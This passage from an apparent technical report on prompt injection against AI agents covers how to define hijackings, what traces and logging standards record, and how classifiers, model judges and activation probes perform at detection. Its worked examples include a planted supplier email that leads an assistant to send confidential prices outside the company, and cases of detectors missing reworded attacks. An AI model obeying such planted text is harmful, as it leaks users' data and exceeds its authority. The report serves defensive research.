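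Kao and colleagues' results do not fully support their claim that hostile and legitimate setup instructions are semantically indistinguishable. A scanner that blocks code flagged 90% of both the hostile and the harmless files, as expected for documents full of commands. But GPT-4o, asked only whether a README was safe, flagged 90% of the hostile files and none of the harmless ones. Its detection rate fell to 30% when the hostile text was in a linked file. Kao and colleagues report these rates only in tenths, so the samples may have been small. Still, the model often detected the attack when it was given the hostile text, which is a good reason for the standard to cover linked documents that the agent opens.

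### Three candidate definitions

A drafter could define an attack by its text, by the user's intent or by the agent's authority. In the supplier example, the employee asked only for a summary, but the assistant also sent out the prices.

Under the text definition, any retrieved text that contains instructions is an attack. A detector can therefore flag the supplier email as soon as it arrives, without information about the user or the tools. But most people who write business mail also send instructions, such as a real account manager who asks the employee to confirm a delivery date, and their emails would cause false alarms. Limiting the definition to instructions addressed to an AI system would remove those false alarms, but it would also exclude the EchoLeak email, whose instructions were addressed to its human recipient. Neither version covers the false bank balance, which works without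 an instruction.

Under the intent definition, an attack is text that departs from what the user wants. The supplier email counts as an attack because finding and sending the price agreement doesn't help summarise the mail. Most of the defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed rely on some version of this idea. The intent definition handles installation better than the text definition does, because the user wants the agent to follow the README's ordinary steps.

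Its weakness is that somebody has to work out what the user wants. If the employee had written "deal with whatever the supplier needs", a request for the price agreement might be part of the job. Wang and colleagues point out that vague prompts leave a defence with no clear intent to compare against. Two auditors could disagree about the same prompt, which is a serious fault in a requirement. The definition is also too broad. An honest email asking for a delivery date departs from the request for a summary, even if the assistant only summarises it.

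Under the authority definition, an attack occurs when the agent takes an action beyond the authority it was given. If authority means access rights, no attack occurred, because the assistant has the employee's rights and she may open the price agreement and visit any website. This is the confused deputy problem again. Authority therefore has to mean what the agent may do for a particular task. A request to summarise mail might permit the assistant to read mail and related files, but not to send their contents outside the company. The file search would then be allowed, and the attack would occur when the assistant fetched the attacker's address.

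The table applies the three definitions to six cases.

| Case | Text contains instructions | Text departs from the user's intent | Action exceeds authority for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile supplier email; user asked for a summary | Attack | Attack | Attack, when the prices leave |
| Honest email asking for a delivery date; user asked for a summary | False alarm | False alarm | No attack if the assistant only summarises it |
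| Ordinary README commands; user asked for installation | False alarm | No attack | No attack |
| README step that uploads a private file | Attack | Attack, if the auditor reads the request narrowly | Attack |
| False balance; user set a condition on a transfer | Missed | Unclear, because the agent follows the user's rule | Attack, if the authority includes the condition |
| Exaggerated praise for a product in search results | Missed | Unclear | No attack if the agent only recommends the product |

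The authority definition works best, but only if authority means more than a list of permitted tools. In the false-balance case, the user authorised a transfer only if the balance was above $5,000. An auditor can check this against the real balance. A rule that only permitted the transfer tool would miss the attack, much as the action-checking defences in AgentPI did.

Defining an attack as any action that exceeds the agent's authority has other gaps. Agents also exceed their authority by mistake, with no attacker involved, so the definition must require that the action was caused by text from someone who had no right to direct the task. The definition also leaves out failed attacks. If the model reads a hostile email and does nothing, it has not exceeded its authority, yet the company would want to know that someone tried. Finally, an authorised action can still cause harm. A README may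 tell the agent to run an installation script that steals data, and because the agent is allowed to run the script, the auditor has to look at what the script did.

A workable standard would probably define two events, hijackings and attempts. A hijacking would be an action that exceeds the agent's authority for the task because of text from a source not entitled to extend that authority. Actions would include the values the agent passes to a tool. An attempt would be text that someone planted to cause such an action, whether or not the agent complied. A standard should count the two separately, because hijackings are easier to establish from what the agent did, while attempts require a judgement about the text and its purpose, so auditors will disagree about them more often. These definitions also settle how to treat fragments passed between agents, at least for hijackings, which occur when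 an agent acts.

### Cases at the edge of the scope

Some prompt injections are not semantic in the ordinary sense. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated search to produce the hostile text, which can be a string that means nothing to a person but still steers the model. Attacks in other papers hid instructions in encoded text or in images. A standard that covered only readable sentences would exclude all of these, although the agent's action and the harm could be the same as in an attack written in plain sentences. A standard that defines a hijacking by the agent's action includes them, and nobody has to decide whether a string has meaning.

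It is harder to decide whether the standard should cover persuasion. A seller can write that its product is the best available, and a shopping agent may rely on that claim. Wang and colleagues ask whether such text counts as prompt injection when nobody can tell it from biased but honest content. The authority definition excludes an exaggerated claim that changes a recommendation but covers one that leads the agent to spend beyond the user's limit. This leaves real manipulation uncovered, but including it would require every detector to judge advertising, and false alarms would be very hard to control.

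Attacks can also waste resources, for instance by trapping an agent in an endless loop. Two of the 37 attack papers studied attacks on availability, and none of the 41 defences protected against them. Each step in such a loop may be permitted, so to cover these attacks, a standard needs to treat a limit on time or spending as part of the agent's authority.

### How existing classifications divide the attacks

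Four existing schemes could supply the standard with vocabulary. One is Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as a draft on 9 November 2026. The previous edition in the series was by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The new draft concentrates on attacks on "agentic SI systems", according to NIST (2026), and indexes them separately so that other documents can refer to individual attacks. SI stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies have had to use for all AI since an executive order of 29 September.

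The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The supplier email would be an attack on a system in use, by an outsider who can plant text and wants confidential data. These categories describe the attacker and the target but not what the user authorised, so they cannot separate a hostile README step from an ordinary one. Other US guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), excludes hijacking from its definition of a control incident by leaving out actions that an adversarial source directed.

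The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, groups risks by what goes wrong in an application. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, supply chain weaknesses, memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents. The list covers all the routes of entry, and its separate category for memory is useful because attacks on memory persist. But the categories overlap. The supplier email is both a goal hijack and a misuse of tools, and a poisoned tool description could also count as a supply chain weakness. Some categories, such as cascading failures, can occur without an attacker. The list has no rule for assigning an event to a single category, so a vendor's claim to cover all ten would give little information about which attacks its product detects.

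MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS separates tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, from the techniques used to achieve them. The supplier email would combine indirect prompt injection with a technique for taking data out through an agent's tools. ATLAS is probably the most convenient scheme for labelling alerts, because security teams already use MITRE's similar catalogue for conventional attacks. However, it catalogues only attacks and not legitimate agent behaviour. A detector has to distinguish the two, and its false positive rate depends on both.

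*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks by "promptware", its term for prompts that behave like malware, as a sequence of seven steps: initial access through prompt injection, privilege escalation through jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement to other systems or users, and actions on the attacker's objective. The sequence helps with long attacks, since a monitor that misses the injection may still catch a later step. However, the supplier email needs little more than the first and last steps, and a false balance may not fit the chain at all. The paper presents the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy, and acknowledges that it does not capture every attack. The chain also takes prompt injection as its starting point, so it does not solve the problem of defining prompt injection.

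A detection standard can use labels from these schemes, but it needs its own rule for what counts as an attack. ATLAS techniques would suit individual alerts, and the kill chain would suit reports on multi-stage attacks. NIST's index could become the common reference once the draft is final. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so anyone writing a detection standard can still check the draft for the terms the standard needs, such as separate terms for an attempt and a hijacking, and request any that are missing.

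## Deciding what to record, who records it and how it is shared

To establish that an agent was hijacked, an auditor has to find out what the agent did, what authority it had for the task, and whose text led it to exceed that authority. This evidence should be recorded in a trace, the ordered record of what an agent read, decided, called and received in one task. Many agents already keep some form of trace, but developers often design it for debugging and cost tracking, so it may lack the text an auditor needs.

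### Fields an investigator needs

A trace that can support a finding of hijacking has to include:

- The user's request, in the user's own words. The auditor needs the original to judge what the user authorised.
- Every text the model read, in order, with a provenance label. This includes tool descriptions, skills, saved notes and messages from other agents, since each of them can carry an attack.
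- Each tool call, with its complete arguments and its result.
- The identity behind each action (the agent's as well as the user's), the permissions it held and any limits on the task.
- The versions of the model, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the settings in force at the time.
- Any approvals, with who gave them, when, and what was on the screen. Someone who agreed to "open a web page" approved less than someone who had the whole address in front of them.

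A provenance label records where a piece of text came from and how far the company trusts it. The software that fetches the text has to attach the label, because an attacker could forge one that came with the text. The label should record origin and trust separately. Origin is a matter of fact, such as the sender's address and whether the message passed the checks for forged senders, while trust depends on company policy, which may change after an incident. Investigators may then want to search old traces for a source the company used to trust.

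Source labels are easy to attach to a whole email but harder to keep accurate afterwards. If a colleague forwards a stranger's message, the mail server records an internal sender, even though an outsider wrote most of the text. Similarly, if a hostile web page causes an agent to write a false note, labelling the note "written by the assistant" would hide the page's role.

A standard could require anything the model writes to inherit the labels of everything in its context window at the time. After the agent visits one outside page, everything it writes in that session would then be labeled untrusted, including sentences the page did not influence. This is tolerable for investigators, who use the label only to narrow their search, but it is a bigger problem for software that uses labels to block actions.

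### A sample trace

The trace below records the supplier attack on the email assistant. Its header gives the user (an employee in purchasing), the agent (email assistant, instance 17), the model and configuration versions, and the permissions (read mail, read files and fetch web pages). The header also sets a limit for the task: no company data may go to an outside address. The approvals field is empty because the assistant never asked for approval.

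| Entry | Event | Content | Provenance label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's request | Summarise recent mail about the supplier | Employee; may direct the task |
| 2 | Tool call: mail search | Supplier's name | Model output, after entry 1 |
| 3 | Tool result | Email A, confirming a delivery date | Supplier's known address; outside, untrusted |
| 4 | Tool result | Email B, with instructions to find the price agreement and open a web address | Unknown sender; outside, untrusted |
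| 5 | Tool call: file search | Supplier's name and "price agreement" | Model output, after entries 1–4 |
| 6 | Tool result | The price agreement | Company file; confidential |
| 7 | Tool call: web fetch | The address from email B, with the prices added | Model output, after entries 1–6 |
| 8 | Tool result | A blank page | Outside website; untrusted |
| 9 | Answer to the user | Summary of the supplier's mail | Model output, after entries 1–8 |

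The arguments in entry 7 reveal the attack because they contain figures from the price agreement and an address outside the company, which breaks the limit in the header. The likely cause is in entry 4, where the same address appears in a text from an unknown sender. Without the arguments, the trace would list only a mail search, a file search and a web fetch, which could also be legitimate research on a supplier. If the text and label of email B were missing, the auditor could tell that prices had left the company but not whether an attacker or a model error was responsible.

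The matching addresses are strong but circumstantial evidence, because a trace lists what was in the context window before a call, and the model may have acted on any of it. An investigator can test the explanation by rerunning the task several times with and without email B and comparing how often the file search and the web fetch recur. A rerun on a newer model that ignores the email would reveal little about the original event, which is one practical reason to record versions and settings.

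### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for the data programs record about their own operation. A span records one operation, with its start and end, and linked spans make up a trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define spans for calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, so an OpenTelemetry trace of the supplier attack could have nearly the same structure as the sample.

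By default, however, it would lack the text that exposes the attack. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the type of operation and the model's provider in every agent span. The agent's ID and version, the conversation's ID and the requested model are "conditionally required", which mostly means required when the application has them. The messages to and from the model, the developer's instructions and the tool definitions are opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name but makes its arguments and result opt-in too. With default settings, entry 7 would contain little more than a tool name and a time.

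The project has good reasons for this. Prompts and outputs are often large and private, regulations may restrict their storage, and the staff who look after a system's performance should not necessarily be able to read its users' mail. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. This would suit a detection standard well, but in April 2026 the document still listed a common format for the references as work to be done.

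Companies often keep only a sample of their spans to save money, which would discard most of the evidence of a rare attack. To address this, the conventions advise software with an external store configured to send the content there whether or not it keeps the span. They also allow software to shorten long messages, so hostile text near the end of a long email could be lost. For reruns, they include fields for the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, and the seed, a number that makes a repeated result more likely.

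The conventions record very little about provenance. Each input message has a role, such as user, assistant or tool. The role would mark both emails A and B as output from the mail search, without recording who wrote them. A retrieved document should have at least an ID and a relevance score, neither of which identifies its author. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of AI fields on the project's main site in late November 2026, has no field for trust, permissions or approvals. Developers can add their own fields, but two companies are unlikely to choose the same names.

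The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to a separate repository in June 2026 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*) and had no official release by 21 August. A standard that relies on them should cite a dated copy, since the field names may still change.

### What the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework records

A security team has to combine an agent's records with those from mail filters, login systems and endpoint software. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) provides a common format, so teams spend less time rewriting field names, according to VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*. Version 1.8.0, which AWS dates to 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, meaning a set of extra fields that software can attach to existing types of event. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a copy of the schema generated from development version 1.9.0, includes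 the same profile.

The profile has a recommended description of the AI model and an optional "message context". According to lmodel, the message context must identify at least the application that made the request or the service that handled it. It can also hold the speaker's role and the number of tokens. Tenzir's *Message Context* adds a recommended name, which can be a conversation ID. An analyst could learn from these fields that the assistant exchanged 9,000 tokens with a certain model in a certain conversation, but not the content of the messages.

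OCSF is more useful for the action. The profile can be part of an API activity event, and lmodel also lists datastore and process events. If the company logs the web fetch as API activity, the event's general fields can hold the user and details of the request, and the profile links the event to a conversation. Entry 7 would then reach the security team in a usable form, but entry 4 would have to stay in the full trace.

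| Field | OpenTelemetry conventions | OCSF's AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Opt-in | No field for the text |
| Texts the model read | Opt-in; ID and score for retrieved documents | No field for the text |
| Provenance label | Role only | Role only |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | None; general event fields may hold some |
| Agent's identity | ID, if applicable | Application or service |
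| Permissions and task limits | None | None |
| Model version | Requested model, if available | Recommended |
| Configuration version | Agent version, if available; instructions and tool definitions opt-in | None |
| Approvals | None | None |

A detection standard could use OpenTelemetry for the full trace and OCSF for alerts. It would have to make the opt-in fields mandatory for the agents it covers and define its own fields for provenance, task limits and approvals. Approvals should be the easiest of these because some agent software already produces the data. Wang, writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, says the company's agent software issues a separate event for each approval.

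### Giving the agent its own identity

When the assistant opens the price agreement with the employee's credentials, the file server's log shows that the employee opened it. The company cannot trace an action to the assistant if it is logged only under her account, and she may have to explain a leak she knew nothing about. The company would also have trouble cutting off the assistant without locking her out.

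NIST argued in August 2026 that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. It named existing tools for this, including OAuth 2.0, a protocol that gives one application limited access to a person's account on another, and SPIFFE, which gives identities to programs. An extension of OAuth 2.0 called token exchange can identify the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor in one credential. The file server could then log the access as "email assistant, instance 17, for this employee", and an investigator could find the matching trace.

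NIST followed the August post, the first in a series, with Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. The tenets appear in a blog post and are not binding, so a detection standard that draws on them would need to restate them as requirements a tester can check, for instance that every tool call carries the agent's identifier as well as the user's.

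The series follows a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the proposal includes keeping the provenance of user prompts and data sources, so NIST is treating identity and provenance as related problems. But the project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the company's own assistant but not a supplier's agent that writes to it, even though attacks can arrive through messages between agents.

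*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a stricter form of identity, in which each agent has a unique, short-lived identity tied to signatures of its code and model. An audit trail that uses these identities would also help show which version of the agent acted.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's work on tracing delegation is at an earlier stage. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the group's San Francisco meeting included an exploratory session on the subject, and asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. Her question matters for a logging standard because a permanent identifier for someone's personal AI assistant would let websites track that person. Short-lived identifiers reduce the risk, provided the company keeps a private record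 of which agent held each one.

### Who holds the evidence

The company that deploys the email assistant holds most of the trace. Only its systems contain the employee's original request, the sender of each email, the limits on the task and any approvals, so the standard should make the company responsible for recording them.

The model provider receives the context window at each call and can confirm which model version replied, which may differ from the version the software requested. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two. The provider should also hand over the results of any filters it ran, any conversation history it stored, and a log of any tools it ran on its own servers. With a hosted agent, as in ShadowLeak, the provider holds nearly the whole record, so a standard should entitle customers to the full trace of any task a hosted agent performs for their users.

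A tool supplier holds the requests it received, the results it returned and the past versions of its tool descriptions. If those versions are dated, they would show whether a description changed after the user approved it. However, a supplier that planted the attack has an incentive to falsify that history. The deploying company should therefore save its own copy of each description and result as it arrives, and check those copies against the supplier's records.

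The parties need a shared identifier to join these records, and the Model Context Protocol no longer provides one through its sessions. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the protocol fill part of this gap. Wang explains that they pass a trace identifier between client and server, so spans on both sides can belong to one trace. Both sides must run software that supports this. A gateway is not a substitute because it does not capture a complete trace, as Wang, whose company sells a gateway, acknowledges.

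The parties also need to keep their records for similar periods. About five months passed between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak to Microsoft and the public disclosure, so a customer checking that whole period for signs of an attack would have needed five months of traces. If one party deletes its records after 30 days, investigators lose its evidence for most of the period, however long the others keep theirs. The standard should set a minimum retention period for all three parties, subject to any legal logging duties, and a deadline for handing records over.

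### Private data, tampering and hostile text in logs

A complete trace of the supplier attack contains the price agreement, so the company now has a second copy to protect. Traces from all staff would contain private mail, personnel files and passwords that people pasted into a chat, and would be a tempting target for thieves.

Deleting sensitive values before storage reduces this risk but can destroy the evidence. If the software blanks out every price, entry 7 no longer shows that the figures in the web address came from the agreement. A better method is to replace each value with a consistent code, so that an investigator can match the same price in entries 6 and 7 without reading it. This works only when the software recognises the sensitive value, which it may not do if an attacker has the agent encode or paraphrase the data before sending it. The company may therefore need to keep the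 original text as well, under tighter access and for less time than the coded version.

The volume of data is easier to manage. Suppose staff run 20,000 tasks a day, each task makes ten model calls, and each call sends 200 kilobytes of text. Saving the whole context window at every call would take 40 gigabytes a day. Most of that text repeats from one call to the next, so saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards would take roughly a tenth as much.

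The log must also be protected from attackers who want to alter it. The EchoLeak attack could make Copilot leave the malicious email out of its cited sources, so an agent's own account of what it read is poor evidence. The software around the model should write the log and send it to a system where the agent's credentials don't permit changes or deletions.

A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 4, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 5. Anyone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside system. The chain can't detect an entry that was already false when the software wrote it.

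Traces can also spread the attack. Many security teams now use language models to sort alerts, and a model that reads the supplier trace also reads email B. The hostile text in that email could cause it to close the alert or, if it has tools, take a more harmful action. The model should have read-only access to the case it is reviewing and no way to send data out, and a person should review a sample of the alerts it dismisses. Provenance labels also help, but they do not guarantee that the model will treat the email as evidence rather than instructions.

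### Sharing what one company learns

Companies warn each other about malware by sharing hashes of the files. This works because criminals often send the same file to many victims. A shared hash won't match a reworded email, because changing one word produces an unrelated hash. Sharing the exact sentence fails, as a network signature does, because an attacker can have a language model reword it with almost no effort.

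Exact indicators remain useful for the parts of an attack that are harder to vary. These include the address of the server that collected the data, the sender's domain, and the hash of a hostile skill or tool description that many users install unchanged. An attacker can replace any of these too, but doing so takes more effort than rewriting a sentence.

Companies could share the wording of attacks as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A recipient could then flag any email whose embedding is close to that of a known attack. Everyone would have to use the same embedding model, and legitimate emails about price agreements might also be flagged. Embeddings can also reveal some of the original text, so sharing them is less private than it looks.

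The sequence of events is probably the most durable thing to share, because rewording the email doesn't change it. In the supplier attack, the agent receives text from an unknown outside sender, reads a confidential file, and then sends data from the file to an address that appeared in the text. Another company could search its own traces for this sequence without receiving the email or the prices, as long as both companies use the same fields for provenance and tool arguments. A different attack would need a different pattern. Some patterns will also match legitimate work, so the report should include a few harmless cases that look similar.

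CVE numbers suit only part of the problem. A CVE number, such as the one for EchoLeak, identifies a particular flaw in a product so that customers and vendors know they are discussing the same one. EchoLeak suited this system because Microsoft could close the gaps in its link filter and its list of permitted sites. But no single patch removes the tendency of language models to follow planted text, which affects nearly every product that gives a model outside text to read. The CVE programme generally gives separate numbers to flaws that vendors can fix separately, so this same weakness may appear under dozens of numbers that do not show the connection.

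MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of weakness rather than individual flaws. Entry CWE-1427 covers the failure to neutralise outside input used in a model's prompt. An incident report could give the CVE number if a product has a fixable flaw, the CWE entry for the underlying weakness, and the sequence of events for use in detection. Some incidents will have no CVE number. For example, when an agent with broad permissions follows a hostile README, there may be no flaw for a vendor to patch. A reporting scheme that required a CVE number would leave these incidents out.

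## Detecting hostile instructions in text

A trace helps an investigator after an attack, but a text detector can act earlier by scanning outside text before the agent's model reads it. In the supplier attack, it would scan email B when the mail search returns it. The software could then delete the email, warn the agent or stop the task.

### How the four kinds of detector work

A trained classifier is a small language model that scores text instead of writing it. Its developers collect known attacks and harmless texts, label them, and adjust the model until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then gives each new passage a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags the passage if the score passes a threshold. The best-known example, Prompt Guard 2, flags text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. Its predecessor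 also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found that category too broad to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, on a data-centre graphics chip, and a smaller version takes 19.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a question and a text, often with the user's request, and generates a verdict. It needs no special training. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the leading example. Its software prompts an ordinary model to check a tool's output for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. The software then finds and deletes those words in the original output, so the agent can carry on with the rest. Each check requires a full model call, which took an average of 0.79 seconds in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based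 Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

A known-answer test detects injected instructions by checking whether they distract a language model from a simple task. In *DataSentinel* (2025), the leading example, the software generates a random seven-character key and asks a test model to repeat it and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the text probably made the model drop its task, so the software flags the text. The developers also trained the test model to be unusually sensitive to injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.14 seconds per check.

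An activation probe reads the numbers inside a model instead of its output. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe takes the list *h* from one layer and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, took the activations just before the agent began its reply. They trained the weights on thousands of such moments, labelled by whether the latest tool result contained an attack. An earlier method, in *Get my drift?* (2024), compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text.

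Because the agent's model computes the activations anyway, a probe should add very little delay. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this reuse of activations as central to proposals for low-compute monitoring. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A company that rents a closed model would have to rely on its provider or also pass the text through a small open model. Dong and colleagues tried the second option and found that a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on other models' traces as those models' own probes did.

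### How much they detect

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers and two small judges on the kind of text agents read. Two of the benchmarks simulate agent work. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office tasks and workplace chat, and τ-bench covers customer service. For these, a program ran the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, so every output was known to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled each output that changed as attacked. A third benchmark, BIPIA, has attacks in emails, tables and programming answers.

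The table gives the share of attacked texts that six of the detectors flagged when Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (classifier) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender (classifier) | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (classifier) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
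| Qwen2.5-7B (judge) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 detects 97.5% of attacks at the same false positive rate, but the test used a private collection of direct jailbreaks, so the figure is of little help in choosing a detector for an email assistant.

Liu traced much of the variation to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but those 53 appeared as short prompts instead of parts of a tool's output. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on agent-style inputs, did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap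 between its training data and the benchmarks. Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts as the test, so all these results are somewhat inflated.

Larger judges do much better on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues found that PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of attacked outputs and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. With the older GPT-3.5, it missed 15.7% and flagged 11.2%. However, AgentDojo's attacks follow a handful of templates, most of which are obviously attacks.

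A judge's detection rate also depends on the wording of its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one small model with four prompts. With the least sensitive prompt, the model detected 11% of indirect injections and had a 1.4% false positive rate. With the most sensitive, it detected 93% and had an 18.9% false positive rate, and it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. A judge's published detection rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt that were tested.

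Detectors performed worst on real documents. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ, 100 of which contained hidden injections. PromptArmor detected 7% of the injections and a version of Prompt Guard detected 5%, each with about half a dozen false alarms. *DataSentinel*'s method detected 87%, but its reported precision implies that it also flagged more than 90% of the harmless résumés. In Shi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, the same method flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs and detected about half of the attacks. One possible reason for the difference is that a long résumé, even a harmless one, can distract the test model from repeating its key.

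More than 90% of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found in hireEZ's résumés contained no instruction, which helps explain the low detection rates. Most were lists of skills in invisible text, which applicants had added to improve their ranking. Many would not count as attempts under the definition proposed earlier, because they were not meant to make an agent exceed its authority. None of this explains the known-answer test's false alarms.

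### What activation probes learn

Dong and colleagues tested probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, where 0.5 is guessing, on attacks, applications and agent instructions that were absent from training. They argue that probes trained on more data rely less on accidental cues, since the gap between training and test scores narrows as the training set grows.

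However, a cue present in both sets would not show up in that gap. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found such cues in AgentDojo. Without using the words or the activations, a simple formula reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on. It used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. Planted text makes an output longer and tends to arrive at predictable moments.

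Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. At the default threshold, probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the twins across six models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. Adding such cases to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%.

The effect on detection was smaller. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds that flagged 1% of normal outputs from the training applications, and counted only the attacks that had fooled the agent. In familiar applications, the retrained probe caught 95% of these attacks and the usual probe caught 79%, but most of that gain came from a better method of fitting the probe. In new applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the usual probe caught 80%.

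A probe detects something about the attack itself. Dong and colleagues' probe reached 0.965 on two benchmarks it had not trained on, although those benchmarks may share some of AgentDojo's cues. Fomin's probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on collections left out of its training. At the default threshold, it flagged about 17% of ordinary business emails in one set, which would make it hard to use alone in an email assistant.

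### Harmless text that looks like an attack

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced the term over-defence for a detector's tendency to flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks. The standard example is "ignore", so a colleague's message saying "please ignore my last invoice" could trigger a false alarm. The paper's test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three such words.

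Recent detectors vary in how often they flag harmless text that contains trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false positive rate of the guard model Granite rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. The counts are small, and the 10.6% represents only 12 prompts. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard* reports a rate of about 3.2% for the detector Prompt Guard 2. *CAPTURE* (2025), a successor to NotInject, places the trigger words in requests that suit a particular application, in six subject areas including programming, films and shares.

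A good NotInject score is weak evidence, partly because a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score, and partly because trigger words are only one cause of false alarms. PIGuard is the later name of the detector from the *InjecGuard* work, and its developers designed it to reduce over-defence. Yet in Liu's test, at its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, enough to interrupt 60% of the tasks. One flagged output confirmed a password update.

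The format of tool outputs seems to be part of the problem. When Liu removed the field names from another set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. Another classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 67% of the harmless outputs in τ-bench. Detectors with high false positive rates on one agent benchmark generally had high rates on the other, so a company can learn a good deal about a detector's false positives from a modest sample of its own tool outputs.

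Probes have more trouble with instructions that people give each other, which are common in business email. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on sentences such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The usual probes flagged 90% of these sentences, and the retrained probes still flagged 33%.

Some systems use a fast detector only to choose texts for a slower second check, so a false alarm adds checking time but doesn't block a task. For a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, Kale and Vishwanath estimate that the usual probe would send 315,000 to the second check at its default threshold. The retrained one would send 74,000. If each check takes a second, that is about 88 hours of checking for the usual probe and 21 hours for the retrained one.

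### Rewording, languages, images and divided instructions

A classifier learns patterns from known attacks, but an attacker can make the same request without those patterns. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible messages. The request may be the only suspicious part of such a message. When Kale and Vishwanath removed the special formatting from attacks in new applications, their retrained probe flagged only 58% of the attacks at the default threshold.

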